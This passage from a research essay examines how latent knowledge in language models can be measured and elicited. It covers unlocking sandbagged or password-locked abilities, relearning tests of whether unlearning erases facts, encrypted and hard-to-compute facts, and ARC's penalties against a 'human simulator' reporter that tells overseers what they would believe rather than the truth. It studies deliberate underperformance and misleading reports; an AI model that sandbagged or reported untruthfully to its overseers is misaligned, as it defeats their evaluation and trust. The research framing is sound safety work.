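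Fine-tuning was still a standard baseline in 2026. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that alters activations rather than weights, using about 40 pairs of recordings. One recording in each pair comes from the model answering honestly, so a password-locked model must be given the password. This is useful for studying locks, but an investigator who already had the password would have little need for the method. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) also reports eliciting locked abilities without changing the weights, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

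### Erased facts

Machine unlearning is further training that aims to remove specific knowledge from a trained model and leave the rest intact. If the model then stops giving the answers, the knowledge may be gone or may only be hidden. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested which had happened by retraining models on some of the facts meant to be erased and asking about others.

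Researchers chose facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events. After trying to erase all of them from Llama 3 8B, they retrained the model on 628 and tested it on another 157.

The retraining could not have taught the model the answers to the test questions. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, with the other facts unchanged. If the erasure had worked, the weights after erasure would be the same in that world as in ours, and so would the 628 retraining facts. The retrained model depends only on those weights and facts, apart from random variation in training, so it would give the same answer in both worlds and be wrong in one of them. Across many such questions, it could do no better than guess. If it does better, the extra information must still have been in the weights after erasure.

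Two small leaks of information remain. Retraining can teach the model the question format, or that most answers fall within a certain range. Deeb and Roger also tried six learning rates and six training lengths, and picked the best combination by test score. Choosing among 36 combinations conveys only about 5 bits, while the answers to 157 four-choice questions contain up to 314 bits. As a check, they ran the same retraining on a model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays. Its best score on the held-out birthdays was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing.

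For facts from pre-training, the erased models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This held for all three erasure methods, at settings where the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on other material. The 88% figure somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing alone would get a quarter of the questions right. If the original model scored 70%, for example, 88% of that would be 61.6%, which is 81% of its lead over guessing. Even so, most of the knowledge survived. Stronger erasure didn't help much. In one case it reduced the model's accuracy on other material to 25%, and retraining still brought back many of the erased years.

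In another experiment, Deeb and Roger made sure that the facts survived erasure by teaching a model invented birthdays through training only the first half of its layers, then applying an erasure method only to the second half. Accuracy on the birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, but retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83%. The test therefore correctly detected knowledge that was known to remain in the model.

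A failure to recover the held-out facts would be less informative, because if a model hid each fact in a different way, retraining on some might not reveal the rest. The method also needs independent facts, which rules out skills like programming.

Later studies found similar results. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), retraining on a tenth of the erased facts raised accuracy on the rest from 0% to over 60% in the most extreme case. The two sets of facts did not overlap, but they may not have been independent. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reused Deeb and Roger's test on models that had almost the same accuracy after erasure. Their accuracy after retraining differed, so the earlier score did not measure how much knowledge was left. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that models recovered the most after retraining when the erasure method had seemed to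 remove the most. One method brought Zephyr-7B's accuracy close to chance, and retraining then raised it by 28 percentage points.

Prompting can miss knowledge that further training recovers. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), a model that had undergone unlearning stayed below 0.1% accuracy when prompted with paraphrased questions and worked examples. Further training raised its accuracy to 78.2%, less than one percentage point below its original level.

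Deeb and Roger object to a simpler test, which counts the training steps needed to restore the erased facts themselves. If restoring them takes 50 steps, nobody can tell whether that is few or many without knowing how many steps a model that lacked the facts would need to learn them.

### Subjects the model never studied

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, made that comparison. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs, on Korean text as well as English, until the two behaved almost identically. When they next trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned much faster at every learning rate they tried, despite their similar behaviour beforehand. A new network that had learned to copy the same outputs from scratch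 was about as slow as the English-only model.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered a subject out of a much larger training set. They removed biology text that might help someone cause harm, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest, and then tried to teach the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of relevant text, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. One fine-tuning run took about 17 hours on two processors, but the datasets and tests it used had cost over $200,000 to create.

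The filtered models still had some relevant knowledge. On questions chosen to be hard to guess, they scored about 34%, compared with 43% for the unfiltered model and 25% for guessing. To check whether unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions explained the gap between filtered and unfiltered models, O'Brien and colleagues trained models on about 99,000 documents of such questions. This raised the scores of both by about two points, so the gap probably reflects a difference in knowledge.

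They also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which had little or nothing about the missing subject. Unfiltered models with added safeguards quickly regained their knowledge, while the filtered models did not improve. However, a model that doesn't regain knowledge this way may still have it. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), training on unrelated samples did not restore erased knowledge, but other changes to the weights largely did.

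In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) applied the same retraining to erased and filtered models with 254 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia. After erasure with RMU, a widely used unlearning method, a model needed 13 million tokens of biology articles to match the unfiltered model's performance on biology. A model trained without biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental articles needed 92 million. The original training text contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so the erased model needed about a tenth of that amount and the filtered models about two-thirds.

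The difference can be much smaller. In Rathi and Radford (2026), *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens to learn medicine as an unfiltered model whose medical knowledge had been erased. When individual medical words and phrases were filtered out instead, the model needed 13 times as many. Document filtering evidently left a lot of medical content in the training data. The resulting model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. The model trained with word and phrase filtering only matched an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation.

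*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found that training can also make a missing subject harder to learn. A filtered model with 1 billion parameters needed about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model's predictions on such papers. A similar model also trained to suppress medical knowledge needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many.

The table compares these costs with what the researchers knew about each model.

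| Study | Model | What it held | Training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt and colleagues | Hidden: programming, maths | The ability | Often one demonstration |
| Greenblatt and colleagues | Hidden: multiple-choice exam | The ability | A few hundred examples |
| Greenblatt and colleagues | Hidden behind random output, scores only | The ability | Not restored by 32,000 attempts |
| Deeb and Roger | Erased: facts from pre-training | Most of the facts, according to the held-out test | 628 other facts |
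| Shilov and colleagues | Erased: biology | Biology before erasure | 13 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | Filtered: biology | Much less biology | 85–92 million tokens |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Filtered: specialised biology | Little of it | More than 305 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Filtered: medicine | Much less medicine | 0.10 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Filtered and suppressed: medicine | Much less medicine | 2.09 million tokens |

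### Right and wrong verdicts

No single token budget classifies every row correctly. An erased model needed 13 million tokens to recover biology, while a filtered model needed 0.10 million to catch up on medicine. Any budget large enough to count the erased model as knowing biology would also count the filtered model as knowing medicine.

Setting the budget as a percentage of pre-training doesn't solve this. One percent works for Shilov and colleagues' models, which were pre-trained on 3.7 billion tokens. The budget would be 37 million tokens, and the erased model needed about 26 million while the filtered ones needed at least 170 million, counting the half of the retraining text that was about other subjects. But for Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model, one percent would be about 200 million tokens, some 2,000 times what it needed. For O'Brien and colleagues' models, it would be 5.5 billion,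 18 times as much as they tried, so their result doesn't show whether that budget would count the knowledge as latent.

The medical result probably reflects the test more than it reflects medicine. A hundred thousand tokens of research papers, about the length of a novel, can't contain much of medicine. The filtered model had learned mostly from educational web pages, so it may have caught up largely by getting used to the style and vocabulary of papers. Shilov and colleagues trained and tested on Wikipedia, where the style was already familiar, and their filtered models needed far more text. A cost-based definition therefore has to specify a target that a model can reach only by having the knowledge, and how well a model predicts a kind of text on average may not qualify.

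Needing a lot of retraining isn't a reliable sign of ignorance either. Glarou and Jaggi also applied RMU to a filtered model, which left it slightly worse on medical questions than their suppressed model. Yet it needed only 0.15 million tokens to catch up, a fourteenth as many as the suppressed model. A model's initial performance evidently doesn't determine how hard it is to teach. Retraining may also have to repair general damage. One erased model in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* improved from 26% to 55% on general questions during retraining, so some of the retraining needed to restore its knowledge had little to do with the erased subject.

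The most reliable verdicts came from comparisons rather than fixed budgets. Deeb and Roger tested facts left out of the retraining, and Lee and colleagues compared two models that behaved alike but had different histories. Someone studying an unfamiliar model can often use the first method if there are enough independent facts. The second requires a similar model that never learned the subject, which may mean repeating all of pre-training.

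### Do planted cases resemble natural ones?

Greenblatt and colleagues list several reasons why a password-locked model may be easier to elicit than one that hides an ability naturally. The lock can follow a simple rule, while a natural failure may depend on the context in complicated ways. Training has also made the good answers unusually prominent in the model, so a few demonstrations may bring them back. The weak answers come from a model that had learned to imitate the good ones, so some are correct, and training by scores can reinforce those.

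In experiments with small models that learned to apply sequences of simple functions, models that had the password lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models that received it later, though still not many. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. A number of demonstrations that is more than enough for a planted lock could therefore be too small for one that arises naturally.

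Planted facts can mislead in the opposite direction. They seem easier to erase than facts from pre-training, so experiments on planted facts alone would make unlearning look more thorough than it is. When Deeb and Roger applied the same methods to birthdays they had added by fine-tuning, two of the three methods left a recovery rate below 35%, compared with at least 88% for facts from pre-training. They suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) similarly found that, in models that process images, erasure removed invented people and landmarks much faster than real ones known from pre-training.

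Natural cases provide some evidence too. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned language models to match medical terms with their code numbers in a standard catalogue. The models reached 100% accuracy on terms for which they already had latent knowledge, and the more latent knowledge a model had, the sooner it learned them. A cost-based definition predicts this. But nobody had planted these facts, so the experimenters had to infer from the model itself which ones it already partly knew.

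## Encrypted and hard-to-compute facts

Processing data cannot add information to it. A network computes its activations from its input, so anyone with the input and a copy of the network could compute the activations too. Information theory calls this the data-processing inequality. For a property T, an input S and any function f,

I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S).

Pimentel and colleagues applied this to BERT. BERT's activations cannot contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does, and they contain just as much if BERT never gives two different sentences the same activations. Pimentel and colleagues think this is a mild assumption, because even random vectors would almost certainly all be different. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite newer results that support it for language models in general, as long as the activations are exact real numbers. On actual computers,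 rounding could lose some information.

If knowing a fact only meant having information about it, a network with random weights would know every fact that its input determines. The people watching the SmartVault would know as much about the tampering as the predictor does, because they have the same footage and list of actions. The same is true of facts stored in weights. Training computes the weights from text and random numbers, so the weights contain no information about the world that the text lacks.

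Someone who has only the footage and the actions may need years to work out that the diamond is gone, while someone with the right activations may need to compute only one weighted sum. Cryptography has the clearest examples of this difference in work, because cryptographers design problems in which all the information needed for the answer is present but finding the answer takes an enormous amount of work.

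### An encrypted message and a product of primes

Suppose a model has memorised a ciphertext, the encrypted form of a 1,000-character English message, but has never seen the 128-bit key. The ciphertext determines the message, because every wrong key produces gibberish. At 8 bits per character there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. If English takes at most 2 bits per character, only about 2²⁰⁰⁰ of those are readable, so the chance that even one wrong key gives a readable text is less than 1 in 2⁵⁸⁰⁰. The model therefore has complete information about the message. Decrypting it takes a fraction of a second with the key, but without the key, if the cipher has no weakness, the model would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ keys, which would take about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion keys per second.

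It seems wrong to say that this model knows the message, since it cannot use the message in any answer or plan. But a cost-based definition can easily imply that it does. If the model can carry out a decryption, it will state the message when a prompt gives it the key. The key has 128 bits and the message up to 2,000, so for a long enough message, even a prompt that also explains how to decrypt is much shorter than the answer. A definition that compares the length of this prompt with the cost of answering without the model would therefore credit the model with most of the bits, which it did contribute in encrypted form.

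The general definition requires only that an elicitation procedure using few resources exists, not that anyone could find it. That made little difference for password-locked models, which researchers could usually unlock without the password. It is a serious problem for encrypted and hard-to-compute facts, where such a procedure may exist but nobody could find it.

Factoring has no key, but finding the factors is also far harder than checking them. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, published the two prime factors of a 270-digit challenge number. Anyone can check them with about 18,000 single-digit multiplications, which take a computer almost no time. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that finding them took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 30 years. Weis used Anthropic's Claude to adapt existing factoring software.

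A model that had memorised the 270 digits a year earlier would have had all the information needed to determine the factors. It would be strange to say it knew them, though, whereas a model trained on Weis's post could recall them.

Program length alone doesn't measure how hard a fact is to compute. A program that factors a number by trying every possible divisor is a few lines long, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues put no limit on running time, so factoring is a simple task by their measure, even without a model. A definition based on program length therefore also needs a limit on computation.

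### Usable information

Pimentel and colleagues knew of no attempt to define ease of extraction, with one possible exception. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had changed the definition of information so that it depends on what an observer can compute. Let V be the set of prediction rules available to the observer. Each rule f takes some data x and gives every possible answer y a probability f[x](y). The remaining uncertainty about Y, for an observer who has X, is the average loss of the best available rule:

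H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y).

H_V(Y) is the same quantity for an observer who has no data and must give one fixed set of probabilities. The usable information that X carries about Y is the improvement:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

(Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, a value that the rules may approach without reaching.) V must also let the observer ignore the data, so that having the data never makes predictions worse. If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals ordinary information.

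Suppose the SmartVault has a camera and a scale. Let x₁ be 1 if the camera shows the diamond and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ be 1 if the scale registers the diamond's weight and 0 otherwise. Someone has tampered with the vault exactly when the two disagree, and all four combinations are equally likely. Together, x₁ and x₂ determine whether someone has tampered, so they carry one bit of ordinary information about it. But a logistic probe can only use a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂, so it can do no better than answer 50% every time, which means x₁ and x₂ carry zero usable information for that probe.

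If the network also computes x₃ = x₁x₂, then x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ is 1 when the sensors disagree and 0 when they agree, so a logistic probe can get arbitrarily close to certainty. Usable information rises from zero to one bit, although x₃ contains nothing that wasn't already in x₁ and x₂. A probe with a hidden layer could have computed x₃ itself, so for that probe the raw sensor readings already carried the full bit.

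Xu and colleagues take V to be a class of language-processing rules, for which an encrypted message carries almost no usable information about its subject. Decrypting the message creates that information. Usable information is also asymmetric, since two primes carry far more of it about their product than the product carries about them. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a network can likewise hold a great deal of information about a property in a form so nonlinear that a linear probe can extract almost none of it.

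Finzi and colleagues limit the observer by running time instead of by a list of rules. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, they look for the program P that minimises

length of P + average of log₂ 1/P(X),

the bits needed to describe the program plus the bits needed to encode the data with its help. They call the first part *epiplexity*, the structure that an observer with this much time can learn from the data. The second part is the *time-bounded entropy*, which is whatever still looks random to that observer.

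The information in a string can be very different for an observer with limited compute than by the ordinary measure. For example, a pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks random. If the seed has 128 bits and the string has a million, the string contains only 128 bits of ordinary information. Finzi and colleagues prove that such strings have nearly the maximum entropy and almost no learnable structure for observers limited to polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. An observer who has the seed can reproduce the whole string.

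Computation can also create structure that an observer can use. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, learned from the rules of its games and a training algorithm, without any human data. Because the rules and the algorithm have short descriptions, AlphaZero's large network contains hardly any information by the older definitions, even though it plays at a superhuman level, whereas it learned a lot by Finzi and colleagues' account.

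Neither definition completely solves the problem of the key. If V contains every fast rule, it contains one with the key built in. The definition uses the best rule in V, whether or not anyone could find it, so for that V the ciphertext is as informative as the message. Counting the program's length, as epiplexity does, hardly helps if someone has encrypted thousands of messages with one key, because the program has to include the 128-bit key only once. The result about pseudorandom strings avoids this by drawing a new seed every time, so that no single program can have the right one built in.

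### Knowing how to answer a family of questions

The same thing happens with one fixed number. A very short, fast program prints the factors of Weis's number, and in a mathematical sense that program existed before anyone wrote it. Factoring is hard only when one method has to work for many numbers that nobody chose in advance.

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, uses families of questions to address the much older problem of logical omniscience. Most formal theories of knowledge imply that people know all the logical consequences of what they know. Someone who knew the rules of chess would therefore know whether White can force a win.

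In an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, most people can work out that 43 × 37 = 1591 but would struggle to find the prime factors of 1591. The two answers have the same content, so if knowledge were a list of facts, it would be hard to explain how anyone could know one and not the other. Aaronson suggests that much of what we call knowledge is a method for answering many questions of some kind in a reasonable time, as when we say that someone knows Spanish. On this view, the two questions differ because people have a fast method for multiplying but not for factoring.

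This avoids omniscience even if people can combine their methods freely. Adding or chaining two fast methods gives another fast method, but Aaronson describes a set of rules for combining methods like this that produces exactly the functions computable in polynomial time, which leaves out many functions.

He also gives an example that looks a lot like latent knowledge. A four-year-old won't understand the question "Is addition commutative?", but if you show her a stack of books and ask whether rearranging them would make it taller, she'll probably answer correctly. Her method works for one form of the question but not the other, much as the SmartVault's predictor can predict the footage correctly while its reporter gives the wrong answer about the diamond.

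Aaronson himself raises several difficulties, one of which is that a question belongs to many families. Telling whether a large number has smaller factors is hard for people in general, but 432,150 ends in 0, so anyone who notices that can answer at once. What someone knows therefore depends on which family they recognise the question as belonging to. Similarly, the result of an elicitation test can depend on the choice of test questions.

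Another difficulty is that theorems about running time describe what happens as problems grow without limit. Perfect play on an ordinary chessboard would take roughly 10⁶⁰ steps, but because that number is fixed, the game counts as easy in theory. Aaronson doesn't think complexity theory is close to solving the problem of logical omniscience, and he offers the theory as a limiting case that we understand well.

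### The waterfall that plays chess

Some philosophers, including Hilary Putnam and John Searle, have argued that what a physical system computes depends entirely on how we describe it. For example, suppose a waterfall has n possible starting states, s₁ to sₙ, and the laws of physics turn each one into a different final state, t₁ to tₙ. If we label each starting state with a chess position, and its final state with a good move in that position, then the waterfall plays chess under these labels. A more careful version of the argument uses permutations of the numbers 1 to n, which can represent any such program.

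Aaronson replies that to choose a move with the waterfall, a player would have to convert the position on the board into a starting state, let the water fall, and convert the final state back into a move. Whoever labels the states has to work out the good moves first. He conjectures that any chess program that consults a waterfall could play equally well without it, using about the same time and memory. If so, the waterfall contributes nothing, however it is described.

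A probe or a reporter also translates activations into answers. If this translation takes as much computation as answering from the raw input, the network hasn't done any of the computation needed to answer. For example, a probe with the key built in can decrypt a message from the activations of any network that preserves the ciphertext. It could decrypt the ciphertext directly just as well, so its success isn't evidence that the network decrypted anything.

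Complexity theorists have a rule for avoiding such empty translations. When they convert one problem into another to show that the second is as hard as the first, they require the conversion to use less computing power than solving the problems would. Otherwise the conversion could solve the first problem itself, without using the second. By the same rule, a probe used for elicitation should be too weak to do the task from the input alone.

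Even a simple probe can get most part-of-speech tags right just by recognising words, so its success is weak evidence that the network had already worked them out. Factoring can provide stronger evidence. Suppose a linear probe reads the factors of large numbers from a network's activations, including numbers that were not in the probe's training data. A weighted sum of digits will not factor a 270-digit number, so the network must have found the factors or memorised them. Difficult computation therefore makes it easier to tell whether elicitation found the knowledge or taught it. The newly invented card game was a problem because it was so easy to teach.

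### Whose cost?

Only someone with the key can get the memorised message out of the model, and it takes them a fraction of a second. If knowledge depends on the cost of elicitation, the model seems to know the message when the key-holder asks but not when anyone else does. That's odd, because whether a witness knows who committed a crime doesn't depend on how good the detective is.

One could use the same standard observer for everybody. Finzi and colleagues do this by choosing an abstract computer and a time limit. The choice of computer needn't matter much, since a method that runs in polynomial time on one design does so on almost any other. Quantum computers are the main exception, and they matter here because they could factor large numbers efficiently.

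But a standard based on growth rates doesn't settle the question for any actual network. As Aaronson points out, a method that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps counts as inefficient, although in practice it would be much faster than one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. In a real case from the end of November 2026, The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reports that Claude models found a quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems behind two encryption standards. The algorithm becomes faster than any previously known method as the problems grow, but at the key sizes people use, it would need far more computation than the older attacks, and even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not be nearly enough. A standard observer for real models therefore needs a fixed limit on the number of operations, and any limit seems as arbitrary as the budgets did.

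Another reply is to treat the model itself as the observer, much as Clark and Chalmers judge a belief partly by how easily the believer can use it. On this view, a model without the key does not know the encrypted message, even if someone with the key could make it recite the text. The SmartVault's predictor knows about the theft if later parts of its computation can readily use that information. This gives one answer for each model and fits how we think about the witness.

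The cost of elicitation is then only evidence of knowledge. Someone still has to decide how much computation the model gets, since a model that can't produce a fact in an immediate answer may be able to produce it after long reasoning.

Even whether a model "uses" a fact can be ambiguous. Aaronson mentions fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. In principle, a predictor could receive encrypted footage and output an encrypted prediction. Some encrypted number inside it would record whether the diamond was gone, and the prediction would be wrong without that number. By ARC's informal signs, this looks a lot like knowledge. Yet the predictor could act on the theft only by producing more encrypted numbers. It is hard to say whether such a system knows about the theft, even if we take the model as the observer.

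Finally, one could accept that this kind of knowledge is relative to the observer, just as whether a shelf is within reach depends on who is reaching. This seems right for misuse. If a model had memorised encrypted instructions for making a weapon, an evaluator would want to know whether any likely misuser had the key. It works less well for the SmartVault, because whether the reporter left something out shouldn't depend on who is investigating. There, it is better to treat the model as the observer, even though some cases remain unclear.

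### Costs that fall

A definition that is relative to an observer is also relative to a date, because observers' methods improve. HAWK, for example, is a digital signature scheme in which users sign documents with a private key and anyone can check the signature with a public one. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that halves HAWK's effective key size. The model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind the scheme that nobody had exploited before. For the small version, HAWK-256, the expected work needed to recover the private key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

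HAWK was a candidate for a US standard that nobody had deployed, but it had survived two years of expert review. Finding the attack took about 60 hours and $100,000. The computation the attack needs still grows exponentially with key size, so larger keys remain impractical to break. If a model had memorised a HAWK-256 public key, the fastest known way to derive the private key from it would now take 67 million times less computation, although neither the key nor the model had changed.

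An encryption scheme can fail completely. Anthropic cites SIKE, an earlier candidate scheme that turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop. Progress in factoring has been slower. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, still considered 2,048-bit numbers too hard for ordinary computers to factor.

Nobody has proved that these facts must stay hard to compute. It is a conjecture that factoring is much harder than multiplying, supported by the fact that many people have tried and failed to find a fast way to factor. The theorem about pseudorandom strings likewise assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. If P = NP, roughly the claim that any solution easy to check is also easy to find, then factoring is easy and one-way functions do not exist. Most experts think P ≠ NP, but Aaronson describes large obstacles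 to proving it.

In November 2026 a rumour spread that an AI company had found a fast way to factor numbers on ordinary computers. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) says the rumour probably came from a set of Google Research papers that established how long the best existing method takes but did not make it faster. That running time gives an upper limit on the computation factoring requires. A claim that a model cannot know the factors of a number it has memorised would need a lower limit, and no known lower limit is anywhere near high enough.

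## Why cheap answers need not be truthful answers

A language model trained on enough text can state that the Great Wall of China is not visible from the Moon and that many people think it is. Either answer takes one short prompt, so a cost-based definition implies that the model knows both what is true and what people believe. That seems right, but someone who trains a reporter to elicit the model's knowledge may be unable to tell whether it reports the truth or the common belief.

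Truth and popular belief agree on most questions, so thousands of correct test answers may not show which one a reporter tracks. In the SmartVault, the direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only when something has fooled the people watching. If both reporters are easy to elicit, that ease doesn't show which one the training produced.

### ARC's penalties on reporters

Christiano and colleagues hoped to make the human simulator lose on cost. Both reporters answer the training questions equally well, so they considered adding a penalty:

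total loss = loss on the questions + penalty.

Training should then favour whichever reporter has the lower penalty. They tried five penalties, and for each looked for a possible predictor with which a bad reporter would still have the lower penalty. Their counterexamples therefore show that a penalty can fail, but not how often it would.

Christiano and colleagues first considered penalizing complexity, which may not favor the direct translator over the human simulator when the predictor is large. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, but that model has a fixed size. The translator only needs to specify where each human concept appears in the predictor, which can become more complicated as the predictor grows. For example, if the predictor represents the world as physical fields, a translator asked how many people are in a room has to get from fields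 to atoms, molecules, solid objects, and finally people. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example isn't very realistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity, but they think that translation may already be complicated for existing networks and that essentially every complexity penalty has this weakness.

Penalising computation time looks more promising. To answer a question, the human simulator has to work out what a person would infer from the footage, while the direct translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. Suppose someone hides the diamond under one of three cups and swaps the cups 10,000 times. A person could label the footage correctly by replaying it slowly, so the human simulator has to follow every swap. If the predictor has already followed them, the direct translator only has to look up the diamond's final position.

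The counterexample is a training set that contains no such problems. If human reasoning about the training footage is easy, the human simulator needs the same amount of computation however large the predictor gets, and the direct translator eventually needs more. Adding very hard problems may not help, since both reporters could fail on one based on encryption. But Christiano and colleagues thought this counterexample "offers much more hope" than their earlier ones, because they could not rule out a clever dataset on which the direct translator would be faster than the simulator.

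Another proposal penalises reporters that depend on variables the predictor computes late. Suppose a robber steals the diamond and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen later rips. The direct translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has inferred the theft. The human simulator can answer only after the predictor has also computed whether the camera will show the rip. The penalty counts the computation behind every variable a reporter reads, plus the reporter's own computation, so a reporter can't lower its penalty by redoing the predictor's work from the start.

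Training a reporter to use less computation may favour untruthful answers. Suppose a robber tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody will ever notice. Right after the tampering, the predictor may not have computed whether the theft will happen, but it is already clear that people will believe the diamond is safe. A bad reporter can answer "safe" as soon as it finds that either the diamond will be safe or people will think so, while the direct translator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the diamond will be safe. If this shortcut ever saves computation during training, training may favour the bad reporter.

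Christiano and colleagues also considered a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works with. A direct translator normally works with only one. It might locate the diamond by comparing the predictor's 38th and 187th variables, which would produce nonsense if those variables stood for something else. The human simulator needs only the footage and the actions, so it works with many predictors and gets a larger penalty. But a bad reporter could avoid the penalty by storing a description of its own predictor and answering with nonsense whenever it is given a different one. This takes little storage if the predictor is simple to describe, like a simulation of a vast number of atoms that all obey the same few laws. They still saw significant promise in the penalty when the reporter is much less complex than the predictor, which they thought was the typical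 case.

Finally, Christiano and colleagues considered penalising answers that are inconsistent across inputs. Given two nearly identical situations, one with obvious tampering and one with slightly better hidden tampering, the human simulator reports the first and denies the second, which looks suspicious when someone compares them. To avoid this, a bad reporter would have to keep its stories consistent across an enormous number of situations, and honesty might take less work. But people can only apply checks they understand, so the work of passing those checks may not grow with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues call this counterargument "very far from watertight" and think it quite possible that some consistency check would give direct translation a large advantage.

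None of the five penalties works in every case. But the group had not given up, and in 2021 Christiano estimated a chance of perhaps 50% that the problem has a solution even in the worst case.

### Where the wrong reporter becomes cheaper

The effect of a growing predictor is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose the human simulator always costs 1,000 units of computation, because people's picture of the world doesn't change. The direct translator costs 10 units for each layer of abstraction between that picture and the predictor's. With L layers, the two cost the same when

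10 × L = 1,000,

which gives L = 100. With 40 layers, the direct translator costs 400 and is cheaper. With 250 layers, it costs 2,500, and the human simulator is cheaper. Making the penalty on cost heavier doesn't change this, because it multiplies both costs by the same number.

Choosing a different budget doesn't help either:

| Budget | Affordable with 40 layers | Affordable with 250 layers |
|---|---|---|
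| 500 | Direct translator only | Neither |
| 1,500 | Both | Human simulator only |
| 3,000 | Both | Both |

With 250 layers, no budget allows the direct translator and excludes the human simulator.

The crossing point depends on the training questions. If harder questions, like the one with the cups, raised the simulator's cost to 5,000 without affecting the translator's, the crossing point would move to 500 layers. Christiano and colleagues left this possibility open. But the simulator's cost could also be much lower than 1,000, because a model trained on human writing already has to predict what people say, and a reporter could reuse that ability. If this cut the cost of simulation to 50, the human simulator would have the lower cost beyond five layers.

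### Too generous and too strict

With 250 layers and a budget of 1,500, a cost-based definition can go wrong in two opposite ways.

The definition is too generous if it credits the predictor with knowing about tampering because an easily trained reporter passes the test, when that reporter is a human simulator that only imitates people's answers. The best defence is that the definition requires correct answers, and the human simulator's answers about hidden tampering are wrong. On this view, the fault lies with the test. Suppose 2% of the test cases involve tampering that people can't detect. The human simulator gets the other 98% right and passes a test that requires 95% accuracy. It would get none right if the test contained only the hidden cases.

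This defence preserves the definition, but nobody can then apply it to the hidden cases, where it matters most, because nobody can label them. Better feedback on the other cases can't fully make up for the missing labels. Friedl (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The agent may instead learn to give answers that people would rate as true. Such training might still work most of the time, since the theorem only rules out a guarantee. The theorem also doesn't cover ARC's penalties, which depend on how a reporter computes its answers as well as on what it answers.

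The definition is too strict if the theft doesn't count as known because honest translation takes 2,500 units of work, since the predictor plainly uses the theft to predict the footage correctly. The best defence of the definition is to compare the work of translation with the work of finding the answer without the predictor. If finding it that way would take a million units, the predictor has saved the investigator 99.75% of the work, and the theft would count as known under a budget set relative to that million.

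That defence fails if translation takes about as much effort as starting from scratch. The investigator then gains nothing from the predictor, much as with the encrypted message. But unlike a model without the key, the predictor uses the information. It seems better to say, in line with the second Codex condition, that the predictor knows about the theft but nobody can easily get that knowledge out.

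### Probes that find something other than truth

If truth were the easiest thing to find in a network, investigators might find it without any labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed a way to do this, called contrast-consistent search. It turns each question into a pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and trains a probe on a model's activations for both. If the probe gives the two versions probabilities p₁ and p₂ of being true, the loss is

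(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)².

The first term is smallest when the probabilities add up to one, and the second keeps the probe from answering 50% every time. The method often did well with very little data, and the paper describes this as a sign that truth is a prominent feature and relatively easy to find.

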